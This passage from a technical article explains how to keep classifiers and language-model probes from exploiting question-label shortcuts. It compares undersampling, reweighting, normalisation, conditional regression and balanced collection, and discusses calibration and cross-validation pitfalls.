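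Uneven weights do waste some data. The *effective sample size* is the number of evenly split answers that would estimate the difference between H and L equally well. If the answers are equally noisy under both labels, it is

4 · n_H · n_L / (n_H + n_L).

This gives an effective sample size of 15 for question A and 50 for A, B and C together, compared with the 10 and 40 answers that undersampling keeps. The advantage grows with the skew but never reaches a factor of two. For example, a question with 1 H answer and 19 L answers has an effective sample size of 3.8, while undersampling keeps two answers. Extra answers with the more common label help less and less. With only five L answers, the effective sample size stays below 20 however many H answers there are.

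Averaging over many undersampling draws has much the same benefit as weighting. Each H answer to A then appears a third as often as each L answer, matching the ratio of their weights.

### When the weights stop mattering

Training minimises a weighted sum of penalties, one for each example. The weights matter when the classifier must accept some errors to avoid others. A flexible model may fit every example and reduce all the penalties to almost nothing. Multiplying them by 0.67 or 2 then makes hardly any difference.

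The mathematics is clearest for a linear classifier. If a straight boundary separates the labels perfectly, ordinary logistic regression ends up at the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Sagawa and colleagues point out that weighting the examples doesn't change this boundary. Undersampling can change it, because it may remove some of those nearest examples.

They compared the two methods on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the rarest group was blond men. With reweighting, the smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group, and large networks exceeded 60%. A large network trained on a balanced subset of 3.4% of the photographs had an error rate of 15.1% on its worst group, and about the same average error as the smallest reweighted network.

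Regularisation, which penalises extreme settings, and stopping training early can both make the weights effective again. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, carefully tuned reweighting of groups averaged 78.4% accuracy on the worst group, almost the same as the 78.8% from undersampling. With weak regularisation and no early stopping, reweighting lost 12 points and undersampling lost 1.5. Undersampling was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 33 for reweighting.

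Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why it matters when training stops. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without re-weighting the loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but needed until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With re-weighting, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace and was improving on both common and rare digits by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without re-weighting eventually reaches the same solution, so re-weighting changes only the order of learning.

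For linear classifiers with more examples than features, reweighting can beat undersampling. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied data with one common and one rare class and found that the usual weights are too small. If π is the rare class's share of the data, r is the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ is the number of features per example, the rare class's relative weight should be

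r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ).

For a 75/25 split like question A's, the usual weight ratio is 3. The formula gives 3.5 with ten examples per feature and 5 with four. With two or fewer, no finite weight equalises the error rates. The derivation assumes bell-curve features and a squared-error penalty, and nobody has worked out an equivalent formula for many questions with different skews.

A probe often has thousands of activations and only hundreds of examples. The raw count would put it well outside this range, but activations are usually redundant. In one CelebA task, three dimensions captured 99% of the variation in the network's features, and Stromberg and colleagues got useful weights by counting only those three. Trying both methods on validation data is safer than relying on the raw number of activations.

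### How much the discarded answers are worth

*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) proves that when one label is rare, no method's worst-case excess error shrinks faster than the inverse cube root of the number of rare examples. More examples of the common label don't improve that rate, and a simple classifier trained on undersampled data achieves it.

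This is a worst-case result, and a method can beat it by exploiting further structure in the data, which question data may well have. For example, if distrust slows people's speech whatever they are asking, surplus H answers to A and surplus L answers to B both help a classifier learn how trust affects speech.

The published results that Chatterji and colleagues collected are mixed. Undersampling matched or came within about 3 points of the best method on four of six datasets, but was 6 points behind on another and 9 behind on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and the shortcut is the presence of words such as "never". *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* suggests that balancing does badly on MultiNLI because the shortcut affects only a small part of the data, so removing it doesn't make up for the lost examples. Per-question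 undersampling should have less of this problem, because it discards nothing from questions that are already balanced.

Some newer methods learn a weight for each example instead of calculating it from counts. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), the best models used different weights for examples in the same group. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks with a method that needs group labels only for a validation set. Needing fewer group labels matters less with set questions, since researchers already know which question each answer belongs to. Learned weights also may not give the two labels equal weight within each question, so they lose the exact guarantee of per-question balancing.

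### Normalising features within each question

Normalisation leaves the labels alone and tries to remove the question's effect on the features. Gauder and colleagues gave the two labels equal weight when calculating each question's average. For one feature x, the calculation is

μ_q = ½ (x̄_qH + x̄_qL), x̃ = (x − μ_q) / σ_q.

Here x̄_qH and x̄_qL are the feature's averages over the H and L answers to question q, and σ_q is the spread around μ_q, also with equal weight for each label. The researchers did this after rescaling by speaker. They computed the averages from the training speakers only and applied them to the test speaker too.

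An ordinary average would absorb part of the effect the classifier is supposed to detect. Suppose a question contributes a fixed amount a_q to the feature, and H answers are higher than L answers by Δ on average. If the typical H answer is a_q + Δ/2 and the typical L answer a_q − Δ/2, the ordinary average is

a_q + (p_q − ½) Δ,

where p_q is the share of H answers. Subtracting it removes a_q but also shifts the answers by an amount that depends on the skew.

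| Question | Share of H | H and L after subtracting the ordinary average | H and L after subtracting the label-balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | +0.25Δ and −0.75Δ | +0.5Δ and −0.5Δ |
| B | 0.25 | +0.75Δ and −0.25Δ | +0.5Δ and −0.5Δ |
| C | 0.50 | +0.5Δ and −0.5Δ | +0.5Δ and −0.5Δ |
| D | 0 | L only, at 0 | undefined |
| E | 1 | H only, at 0 | undefined |

Within A, B and C, the two labels are still Δ apart, but a single threshold no longer works equally well for all three. In D and E, the effect disappears. Over all 80 answers, the average difference between H and L falls from Δ to 0.625Δ.

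The label-balanced average avoids this but is less precise, because it relies heavily on the rarer label. For question A, the effective sample size is 15, so the label-balanced average is as precise as an ordinary average of 15 answers rather than 20.

Undersampling is still necessary after normalisation, because the labels are still skewed and the classifier may still recognise the question. Suppose pauses and pitch rise together in answers to A, while in answers to B one rises as the other falls. After normalisation, each feature has the same average and spread in both questions, but a decision tree can still guess A whenever both are high or both are low. This is a good reason to combine the two methods, as Gauder and colleagues did. Normalisation also can't be used on a new question until someone has collected labelled answers to it under both conditions.

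Researchers have tried a similar adjustment on language-model activations. *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes about 1,500 probes trained on Llama-2-13b-chat's activations to distinguish true from false statements. Subtracting each question's average activation made little difference to logistic regression but clearly improved a method that finds the direction of greatest variation without using labels. This would be expected if each question has both true and false answers. Knowing the question then doesn't help logistic regression predict the label, but differences between questions can still account for most of the variation in activations.

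### Whitening

Probes trained with labels can also favour directions in which the activations vary a lot, because they can use these directions with small coefficients. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, remove this preference by transforming the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. The method improved robustness on standard benchmarks. It requires no record of the confound, so it could help when question identities are missing.

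However, whitening does not remove the statistical reason to use the question. Holstege and colleagues analysed a classifier with one true feature, one shortcut feature and many noise features. If ρ is the correlation between the shortcut and the label, and σ² is the noise variance in both the true feature and the shortcut, their result implies that the classifier's reliance on the shortcut, relative to the true feature, approaches

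ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²).

The simulation used a ρ of 0.8 and a σ² of 0.01, so the ratio was 0.02. Raising σ² to 1 would raise the ratio to 0.59. Whitening therefore works best when the true signal is clear, but signs of a speaker's mental state are usually faint.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Another approach is to train only on differences between answers to the same question. If each feature is the sum of a question offset a_q, an effect of the label and some noise, then subtracting an L answer from an H answer to the same question gives

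(a_q + Δ/2 + noise) − (a_q − Δ/2 + noise) = Δ + noise.

The offset cancels whatever its size. Compare this with the overall difference between the average H answer and the average L answer in the five-question data. Question A supplies 15 of the 40 H answers and 5 of the 40 L answers, so a quarter of its offset remains. The same calculation for the other questions gives

Δ + ¼ (a_A − a_B − a_D + a_E).

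If A and E are long questions and B and D short ones, a probe based on this difference will partly measure length.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used pairs of answers to study what probes of language models detect. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, and randomly chose one of each per question. With complete pairs, the difference between the overall averages for correct and incorrect answers equals the average difference within questions, so the simplest kind of probe needs no further correction.

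*Conditional logistic regression* uses the same idea without limiting each question to one pair. It starts from an ordinary logistic model in which each question has its own base rate:

log-odds of H = α_q + β · x.

Take two answers to the same question, with features x₁ and x₂, and suppose exactly one has label H. The probability that it is the first is

e^(α_q + β·x₁) / (e^(α_q + β·x₁) + e^(α_q + β·x₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(x₁ − x₂))).

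The factor e^(α_q) appears in every term and cancels, so the skew can't influence β through the base rate. For question A, the method compares the actual set of five L answers with all 15,504 possible sets of five from the 20. Every set leaves the same number of H answers, so α_q cancels, and the method still uses all 20 answers.

The labels of a one-sided question can be arranged in only one way. All ten answers to D have label L, so once the method takes that total as given, the probability of the observed labels is 1 for every value of β. The answers to D therefore provide no information about β, and neither do the answers to E.

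Another option is to fit ordinary logistic regression with a separate α_q for every question, but this works well only when each question has many answers. With one H answer and one L answer per question, the best-fitting α_q puts the midpoint of each pair at even odds, and the estimate of β is exactly twice as large as in the conditional method. The classifier would rank answers to the same question in the same order as the conditional method does, but it would be far too confident.

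Neural networks can use the conditional formula too, with a score f(x) in place of β · x. Any part of the score that depends only on the question cancels in f(x₁) − f(x₂), so training neither rewards nor penalises it. A new answer's score can therefore still include an offset from its question, which makes scores hard to compare between questions. Normalising the features first would reduce this problem for familiar questions.

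### Collecting balanced data

The best time to remove skew is before collecting the data. An experimenter who assigns the conditions can use every question equally often in each, as Ma and colleagues did with their three tasks. An experimenter can't assign the label when it is a person's illness, but a researcher studying a language model's errors can ask each question repeatedly until the model has given both correct and incorrect answers, unless it always succeeds or always fails.

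Researchers have used balanced collection longest in visual question answering (VQA), where a program answers questions about images. The answer is the label, and the image corresponds to the response in the earlier examples. A program can often guess the answer from the question alone, for example by answering "white" to every question that begins "What color is the".

*Yin and Yang* (2015) addressed this for yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes by adding scenes to an existing dataset, so that nearly every question had the answer "yes" for one scene and "no" for a closely related one. As *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) explains, always giving the most common answer is then right about half the time, but never for both scenes in a pair. Scoring by pairs therefore reveals this shortcut more clearly than ordinary accuracy does.

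*Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) introduced the second version of the main VQA dataset, which extended the idea to photographs and to other kinds of answer. It paired each question with two similar images that had different answers. An existing model, HieCoAtt, answered correctly for both images in 13.5% of pairs when trained on the unbalanced data and in 17.7% when trained on the balanced data. Even after balanced training, it gave the same answer for both images in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9%, and so got at least one wrong in each of those pairs.

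Pairing doesn't make all answers equally common. If the first image shows a white dog, the dog in the second may be black or brown, so "white" can remain the best guess for questions about colour. According to *On the Significance of Question Encoder Sequence Model in the Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2021), models could still benefit from such patterns at test time. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) re-split the VQA data as VQA-CP, in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test data. A model that relies on these patterns will do badly on the test, although they remain in the training data.

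*On Modality Bias Recognition and Reduction* (2022) reports that many models did much worse on VQA-CP. It also notes that balancing a dataset is often slow and laborious, so many researchers have tried to change the models instead.

### Withholding the question

The simplest change is to give the classifier only the response, which for interview transcripts takes little more than deleting the interviewer's lines. The classifier then can't read the question directly, but the labels are still skewed across questions, and the length, pauses and wording of the response still carry traces of the question.

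Withholding the question may also remove information that the classifier needs to interpret the response. In VQA, it would make the task impossible. For a probe of a language model, withholding the question is hard even to define, because the model has already processed the question when it produces the activations for its answer.

*Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) keeps the question as an input but tries to hide its link with the answer. A second model, the adversary, predicts the answer from the main model's internal representation of the question. Training adjusts that representation to make the adversary fail, and also rewards the main model for changing its confidence when it receives the image. Making one adversary fail does not guarantee that a stronger one would fail too, so this method is weaker than the exact balance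 that undersampling provides. Hiding the link can also conflict with keeping enough information about the question for the main model to answer it.

### The methods compared

The table assumes two labels and a record of which question each answer belongs to.

| Method | What it removes | What it needs | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | The link between question and label in the training data | Both labels for each question | Question traces in the features |
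| Reweighting | The same link, in the weighted data | Both labels for each question, and a model that does not fit the training data perfectly | The shortcut, if the model is flexible enough to ignore the weights |
| Normalisation | The question's effect on each feature's average and spread | Both labels for each question, including any new ones | Skewed labels, and patterns across several features |
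| Pairs or conditional regression | Additive question offsets during training | At least one answer with each label for each question | Question offsets in the scores of single answers |
| Balanced collection | The skew itself | Control over the conditions, repeated attempts or matched material | Uneven answers within a type of question |
| Withholding the question | Direct access to the question | Responses that can be separated from questions | The skew, and question traces in the responses |

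## What balancing costs: data, selection and base rates

Nearly all of these methods need questions that have at least one answer with each label, and some datasets contain very few. Balancing also changes which questions the classifier learns from and what its probabilities mean.

### How much data survives

Per-question undersampling keeps 2 · Σ min(n_qH, n_qL) answers, which was half of the five-question data and at most two-thirds of the recordings in the distrust experiment. If each question has only one answer, as in many tests of language models, every question is one-sided and undersampling discards all the data.

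Asking a language model each question several times helps less than one might expect. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, had three models answer factual questions six times each. On one attempt the model always took its most probable next token. On the other five it chose tokens partly at random, with a temperature (the setting that controls the randomness) of 0.5. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA:

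| Correct answers out of six | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 15,829 | 66.0% |
| One to five | 816 | 3.4% |
| None | 7,356 | 30.6% |

Balancing keeps two, four or six answers to each mixed question, so it would keep between 1,632 and 4,896 answers out of 144,006, or 1.1% to 3.4%. Given the link between data loss and the shortcut, a question-only rule would be right for at least 98% of all 144,006 answers. The other two models had similar shares of mixed questions, and even on a harder dataset no model's share exceeded 5.3%. Simhi and colleagues set aside the mixed questions, the only ones balancing would have kept, because they wanted to separate facts a model knows from facts it doesn't.

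More attempts produce more mixed questions. If the model has the same chance p of being right on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts include both a right and a wrong answer is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of a right answer | Mixed after 6 attempts | Mixed after 32 attempts | Average answers kept from 6 | Average answers kept from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | nearly 100% | 4.1 | 27.5 |
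| 90% | 47% | 97% | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| 99% | 6% | 28% | 0.12 | 0.64 |

The same figures apply to questions the model gets wrong 90% or 99% of the time. Sampling more answers makes many one-sided questions usable, but each of these questions contributes few answers. If the model gets a question right with probability p, then however many answers are sampled, balancing keeps on average at most 2 · min(p, 1 − p) of them, or 2% when p is 99%.

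A higher temperature makes answers more varied. With a temperature of 1.0 and eight attempts per question, Lu found that an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave both right and wrong answers to 3,682 of 17,856 questions about film actors (21%), compared with 6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's share was 49% in mathematics, but Lu had already removed the problems that a smaller model solved on all eight attempts. The two studies used different questions, so temperature may not explain the difference between them. Raising the temperature also means that more of the errors will be accidents of random choice that the model would seldom make in normal use.

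Changing the prompt can also produce varied answers. When Simhi and colleagues added instructions to be truthful and accurate, Llama gave wrong answers to about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it had answered correctly six times out of six. That is about as many questions as had mixed answers to begin with. But if the right answers come from one prompt and the wrong answers from another, a probe can learn to recognise the prompt. Balancing every combination of question and prompt would prevent this, but it would make most of those questions one-sided again.

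### What the lost data does to the classifier

The best evidence on the effects of losing data comes from medicine, where researchers often undersample because the condition they want to predict is rare. They balance the classes rather than the questions, but they discard data in the same way.

In theory, undersampling can improve a classifier's ranking. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, describe two opposing effects. Undersampling spreads out the low probabilities of the rarer label, which makes those examples easier to rank. It also leaves less training data, which makes every estimate noisier. If p is the true probability of the rarer label, β is the share of the commoner label that survives, and ν and ν_s are the variances of the estimates before and after undersampling, the ranking of nearby examples improves when

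β / (p + β(1 − p))² > √(ν_s / ν).

For question A, where balancing keeps 5 of the 15 H answers, β is 1/3. The left-hand side is 3 for an answer that is almost certainly H and 1/3 for one that is almost certainly L. It falls below 1 when the probability of L exceeds 37%, and above that undersampling can only make the ranking worse.

In practice, the gains seldom appear. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues simulated 24 situations using logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). Undersampling never raised the median AUROC above that of models trained on all the data, and often lowered it, especially when the condition was rare, the training set was small or there were many predictors. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Tipping the Balance* (2026), using ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000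 patients. The typical change in AUROC was −0.004, which was not statistically significant. The two largest changes they report fit the idea that sample size matters. Undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 on 3.7 million blood-glucose measurements, but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.65 in a study of 5,636 people, about 3% of whom died of cardiovascular disease.

These results give reason to expect noisier classifiers after balancing, but they don't justify leaving a shortcut in place. Clinical researchers undersample hoping to raise AUROC, whereas per-question balancing often aims to remove a shortcut that was raising it.

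### Which questions survive

Balancing keeps only questions that Llama sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so the remaining questions are not a random sample. In the TriviaQA results, at least 91% of Llama's wrong answers came from questions it never got right, and balancing drops all of these answers. Of the questions that remain, those with an even split of right and wrong answers contribute the most data. With many attempts per question, one that Llama gets right half the time contributes five times as many answers as one it gets right 90% of the time.

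A probe trained on these answers learns to tell good attempts from bad ones on questions the model can answer but sometimes doesn't. It may help little when the model lacks the fact. Simhi and colleagues found signs that the two kinds of error differ. They took the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers and added it to the models' activations as they answered. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the models had always got right under the original prompt, but only 5% to 7% on questions they had never got right. Neither group consists of mixed questions, so the evidence is indirect.

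Interviews would produce a different selection. Suppose we balanced individual answers to a follow-up question about therapy, which an interviewer asks mainly after hearing of an earlier diagnosis. Most of the answers would come from depressed people, and balancing would keep every answer from the few people who weren't depressed. Many of those few may have recovered from depression. The classifier would then partly learn to tell current depression from past depression, which is harder than telling depressed people from people who have never been ill.

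An AUROC measured on mixed questions describes only questions like those, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all errors a probe would catch. Lu kept a pair of answers only if the model also gave a confident judgement of both, which cut one model's mathematics questions from 1,584 to 362. Lu describes the results as applying to this diagnostic subset and does not use them to estimate how often such cases occur in ordinary output.

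A poor result needs even more care, because a balanced probe can score near chance even when the model has an internal signal that it lacks a fact. That signal may be the same on every attempt at a question. Balancing treats anything constant within a question as part of the question, so it removes the evidence that the signal predicts errors. A near-chance score shows only that the probe failed to tell one attempt from another. Comparing the model with its peers, as Ashuach and colleagues did, is a better test for such a signal.

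A good result is easier to interpret. If a probe separates right from wrong answers to the same questions on fresh data, it must be detecting something other than the question. This holds even if only 3% of questions had both right and wrong answers, though we can't conclude anything from it about the other 97%.

### Probabilities for a 50/50 world

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, among answers to which it gives an 80% chance of being H, about 80% are H. After balancing, half the training answers to every question are H, so the classifier's probabilities are suited to data with that same split.

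The odds formula from earlier, which multiplies a factor from the question by a factor from the response, shows how to convert them. Balancing sets the question's factor, p_q / (1 − p_q), to 1. It picks answers at random within each label, so on average it leaves the response's factor unchanged. The odds in the balanced data therefore equal the response's factor, and taking logarithms gives

log-odds(real) = log-odds(balanced) + log(p_q / (1 − p_q)).

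Suppose the classifier gives an answer to question A a 0.60 probability of being H, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Three-quarters of the answers to A are H, so the base rate contributes odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 0.82. For question B the same 0.60 becomes 0.33, and for C it stays at 0.60.

The correction puts the question's information back. If a classifier had learned nothing and gave every answer a probability of 0.5, its corrected output would be p_q, the same as the question-only rule. The correction also amounts to using a different threshold for each question. An answer to A counts as H if the balanced output is above 0.25, and an answer to B counts as H if it is above 0.75.

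Base rates are hard to estimate from a few answers. A has 15 H answers out of 20, so a 95% confidence interval for its share of H runs from about 0.53 to 0.89, and the corrected probability could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.92. For D and E, the formula gives 0 and 1 whatever the response, which is far too confident after only ten answers each. Adding one imaginary answer of each label would make the base rates less extreme, but it would not help the classifier interpret responses to D and E, because it never trained on any.

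For a new question, p_q is unknown, so the correction is undefined. We could use the average base rate over all questions, or predict p_q from the question's subject and wording. The predictor would be a question-only classifier like the one behind the AQE, with the same risk of failing on unfamiliar subjects. Even a p_q known from an experiment may be useless outside the laboratory. In the distrust study, the star ratings and question lists determined how often each question occurred in each condition, but real users of a voice assistant follow no such schedule.

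### Evidence on calibration

The analysis of this problem is older than the recent clinical studies. In *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015) examined how undersampling biases a classifier's probabilities. The companion paper on when undersampling is effective gives the conversion as

p = β p_s / (β p_s − p_s + 1),

where p_s is the probability of the rarer label after undersampling. For the answer to question A, p_s is 0.40 and β is 1/3, so the probability of L is 0.18 and that of H is again 0.82.

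The clinical results match the theory closely. Andersen and colleagues report the *calibration intercept*, the amount to add to the predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. After undersampling to equal classes, this intercept should be close to the log-odds of the outcome's real frequency.

| Outcome | Real frequency | Expected intercept | Measured intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
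| Survival of sepsis | 92.6% | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 |

Some datasets fit less well. For episodes of low blood sugar in the coming week, the expected intercept was −2.24, but the measured intercept was −1.02.

When the outcome is rare, the errors are large enough to affect treatment. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues built models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, using data in which 20% of the women had malignant tumours. The models trained on balanced data overstated the risk so much that using them to select women for treatment at a threshold of 30% or more would have been worse than treating nobody. Lowering the threshold of an ordinary model improved the detection of malignant tumours at least as much as balancing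 did.

In their simulations, re-estimating the intercept on the original data corrected the average predictions, except for an ordinary logistic regression with 24 predictors and only about 50 training examples. But a single intercept cannot correct the effects of per-question balancing. The five-question data has equal totals of H and L both before and after balancing, so the overall correction is zero. If the classifier were perfect for balanced data, 82% of the answers to A with an output of 0.60 would be H, compared with 33% of those to B. Across A and B together, the figure would be exactly 60%, so a calibration check that pooled the questions would show no error.

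The conversion is also less reliable for decision-tree classifiers, the kind used in the distrust study. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) shows that the conversion can produce poorly calibrated probabilities, particularly with a balanced random forest, which balances the data separately for each tree. The formula is exact for true probabilities, but a forest only estimates them.

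Another option is to learn the conversion from held-out data that has not been balanced. *Platt scaling* does this by fitting an S-shaped curve that maps the classifier's output to the observed frequencies. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) warn against using the method automatically. They conclude that it might be appropriate if it would also have calibrated the same kind of model trained on all the data.

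Sources disagree somewhat about how much of the damage recalibration can repair. According to the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), recalibration did not always work in simulations by Carriero and colleagues. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, concludes that one recalibration step repairs such damage, but tested this only after SMOTE, which adds artificial examples of the rarer class. Across Liu's five datasets, SMOTE raised the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies only from 0.052 to 0.061, while undersampling raised it to 0.186.

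In Liu's most extreme case, a dataset with 70 negative examples for every positive one, undersampling left about 50 training examples and the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes the rise to the small sample, because a control model trained on an equally small balanced sample did just as badly. But both samples were balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the wrong base rate. A model that had learned nothing and always predicted 50% would have a gap of about 0.49 from the base rate alone.

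### When to keep the question's information

Whether to restore the base rates depends on what the classifier is for. Some systems decide whether a language model should answer a question or *defer* it to a person or a stronger model. Such a system needs the best available estimate of the chance of an error, and the question's difficulty is good evidence. If H means a correct answer and L an error in the five-question data, deferring on every answer to questions B and D would pass on 30 of the 80 answers and catch 25 of the 40 errors, while deferring on 30 answers chosen at random would catch about 15.

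Such a system may not need balancing on familiar questions. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out that balancing followed by recalibration is worthwhile only if it improves the ranking. A model trained on all the data would use the base rates from the start.

Seo and colleagues object that predictors relying on question information do well on benchmarks but fail in practical use. This objection is strong when users ask about new subjects, or when the shortcut comes from mistakes in the answer key. It is weaker when the system will receive the same mix of questions it trained on, because the base rates will still hold. A designer who expects the mix to change could update the base rates separately, without retraining the balanced classifier.

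Using question information is much harder to justify when the result is meant to support a claim about self-knowledge. Seo and colleagues criticise SelfAware, a dataset that tests whether a model can separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones such as "What is a happy life?" The labels are the same for every model, however much it knows. A system that should decline philosophical questions can reasonably use this distinction, but drawing it requires an understanding of the question, not of the system's own limits.

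The same reasoning applies to speech. A company can use the questions customers ask to predict when they are likely to distrust its assistant. But a researcher who claims that distrust changes the way people talk can't use them, because a score that partly reflects the question would overstate the evidence from people's voices.

Clinical screening is harder to classify, because a follow-up question about therapy is real evidence of illness. But the clinician already has that evidence and may count it twice. Suppose the question alone puts the odds of depression at 3 to 1, and the person's manner of speaking raises them by a factor of 1.5. The correct odds are 4.5 to 1. If the tool reports 4.5 to 1 and the clinician multiplies by 3 again because of the question, the odds become 13.5 to 1, a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.82. If the tool reported only the factor of 1.5 from the manner of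 speaking, the clinician could combine it with everything else they know.

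## Testing a classifier after balancing

Per-question undersampling splits the data into training and test parts, then balances the training part. Balancing before splitting can push a classifier's score far below chance. Even with the correct order, the test score can be misleading if the test answers are skewed or if the score mostly compares answers from different questions.

### The reverse shortcut

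After balancing, question A in the five-question data has five H answers and five L answers. If we hold out one H answer for testing, four H answers and five L answers remain, so a question-only rule trained on them wrongly predicts L. If we hold out an L answer instead, the rule wrongly predicts H. Testing every answer this way gives an accuracy of 0%. The AUROC is also 0, because each held-out H answer to A scores 4/9 and each held-out L answer scores 5/9, with the same reversal in B and C.

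The question still predicts the label here, but in the opposite direction from the one the rule learned in training. Holding out more answers weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If a random split holds out two of the ten answers to A, there is a four in nine chance that both have the same label. The rule then gets both wrong, because the other label is more common in the training set. Otherwise the training labels are tied and the rule gets one of the two right, so its expected accuracy is 28%. For a question with 50 answers of each label and a fifth held out, the expected accuracy is about 42%.

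A classifier that also uses the response is less affected. Having four H answers and five L answers to a question in the training data multiplies the odds of H by only 0.8, which matters only when the response is ambiguous. The effect is worst when a question has one answer of each label, because holding out one leaves only the opposite label in the training data for that question.

In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) measured the effect on pairs like these by training probes of a Qwen model to detect when a passage contradicts the model's memory. The dataset, NQ-Swap, has two versions of each example, one with a false answer swapped into the passage. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, so the test example had a near-copy in training with the opposite label. At layer 8, one of the model's earlier layers, the probe's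 accuracy was 0.244, about half the chance level. It was 0.56 when Yen kept both versions on the same side of the split. Leakage between training and test data usually inflates scores, as it does with speaker identity, so a researcher who watches only for suspiciously high scores could miss leakage that lowers them.

One remedy is to balance the labels within each training fold, the part of the data used for training in one round of cross-validation. Undersampling after the split makes each question's label counts equal, so the classifier can't learn to predict the label from the question alone. Another remedy is to group the split by question, which keeps all the answers to each question together. If all ten answers to A are in the test data, the other questions are still balanced.

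Grouping cross-validation folds by speaker can leave the training data unbalanced even when the full dataset is balanced. Suppose 20 speakers each answer questions A and B once. Ten answer A in condition H and B in condition L, and the other ten do the reverse, so both questions are balanced. Holding out a speaker from the first group leaves nine H and ten L answers to A, and ten H and nine L answers to B. The question-only rule then predicts L for A and H for B, so it gets both of that speaker's answers wrong. The same happens when each of the other 19 speakers is held out. Balancing each training fold fixes this, as does holding out one speaker from each group at a time.

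*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart et al., 2017) describes the same failure in brain imaging. In its example, each of four scanning runs has two conditions, and their order is reversed in half the runs. The signal depends only on order. It is 10 in the first trial of a run and 20 in the second. A t-test correctly finds no difference between the conditions, because both have values of 10, 10, 20 and 20. A classifier trained on three runs and tested on the fourth gets everything wrong. Holding out two runs, one with each order, gives exactly 50% accuracy. Choosing the order at random for each run gives 50% only on average. A single experiment would give 0% with probability 3/8, 75% with probability 1/2, and 100% with probability 1/8.

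Adjusting the features before splitting the data can also push scores below chance. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) predicted gender from brain scans and treated brain size as a confound. When they removed the effect of brain size from the whole dataset before splitting it, some scores fell significantly below chance. Estimating the effect from only the training data in each fold removed this bias. The averages used to normalise features within each question should likewise come only from the training answers.

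### Natural or balanced test data

Whether to balance the test data is a separate decision from whether to balance the training data. We can compare three classifiers on the five-question data. The first uses only the question. The second uses only the speaker's voice and is right 65% of the time for each label on every question. The third combines the question and the voice in the best way for the natural, unbalanced data. Because the voice gives odds of less than 2 to 1 for either label, the third classifier uses the question to predict the label for A, B, D and E, and the voice for C.

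| Classifier | Accuracy on natural test data | Accuracy on balanced test data |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 75% | 50% |
| Voice only | 65% | 65% |
| Best combination for natural data | 79% | 57.5% |

The voice classifier ranks last on the natural test data and first on the balanced data. Results on natural data estimate how often a classifier will be right on the same questions with the same label proportions. Someone deploying the classifier needs this figure, after any correction for base rates. Someone claiming that distrust changes the voice needs the results on balanced data, which estimate how well the classifier separates the labels when the question doesn't help predict them. Those results apply only to mixed questions.

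Reporting both figures takes little extra work, since we can calculate them from the same predictions. We don't need to discard test answers to calculate a balanced accuracy. For question A, we can count each of the 15 H answers as a third of an answer and each of the five L answers as one. This gives the average accuracy over all possible balanced draws. Pepino and colleagues reported only unweighted accuracy on unbalanced test recordings, which is partly why their 0.55 is hard to interpret.

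Setting aside a balanced test set in advance leaves fewer examples of the rarer label for training. If we reserve two H and two L answers to question A, the training data keeps 13 H and three L, so its share of H rises from 75% to 81%. Undersampling would then leave three answers of each label instead of five. With cross-validation, no answer is permanently excluded from training.

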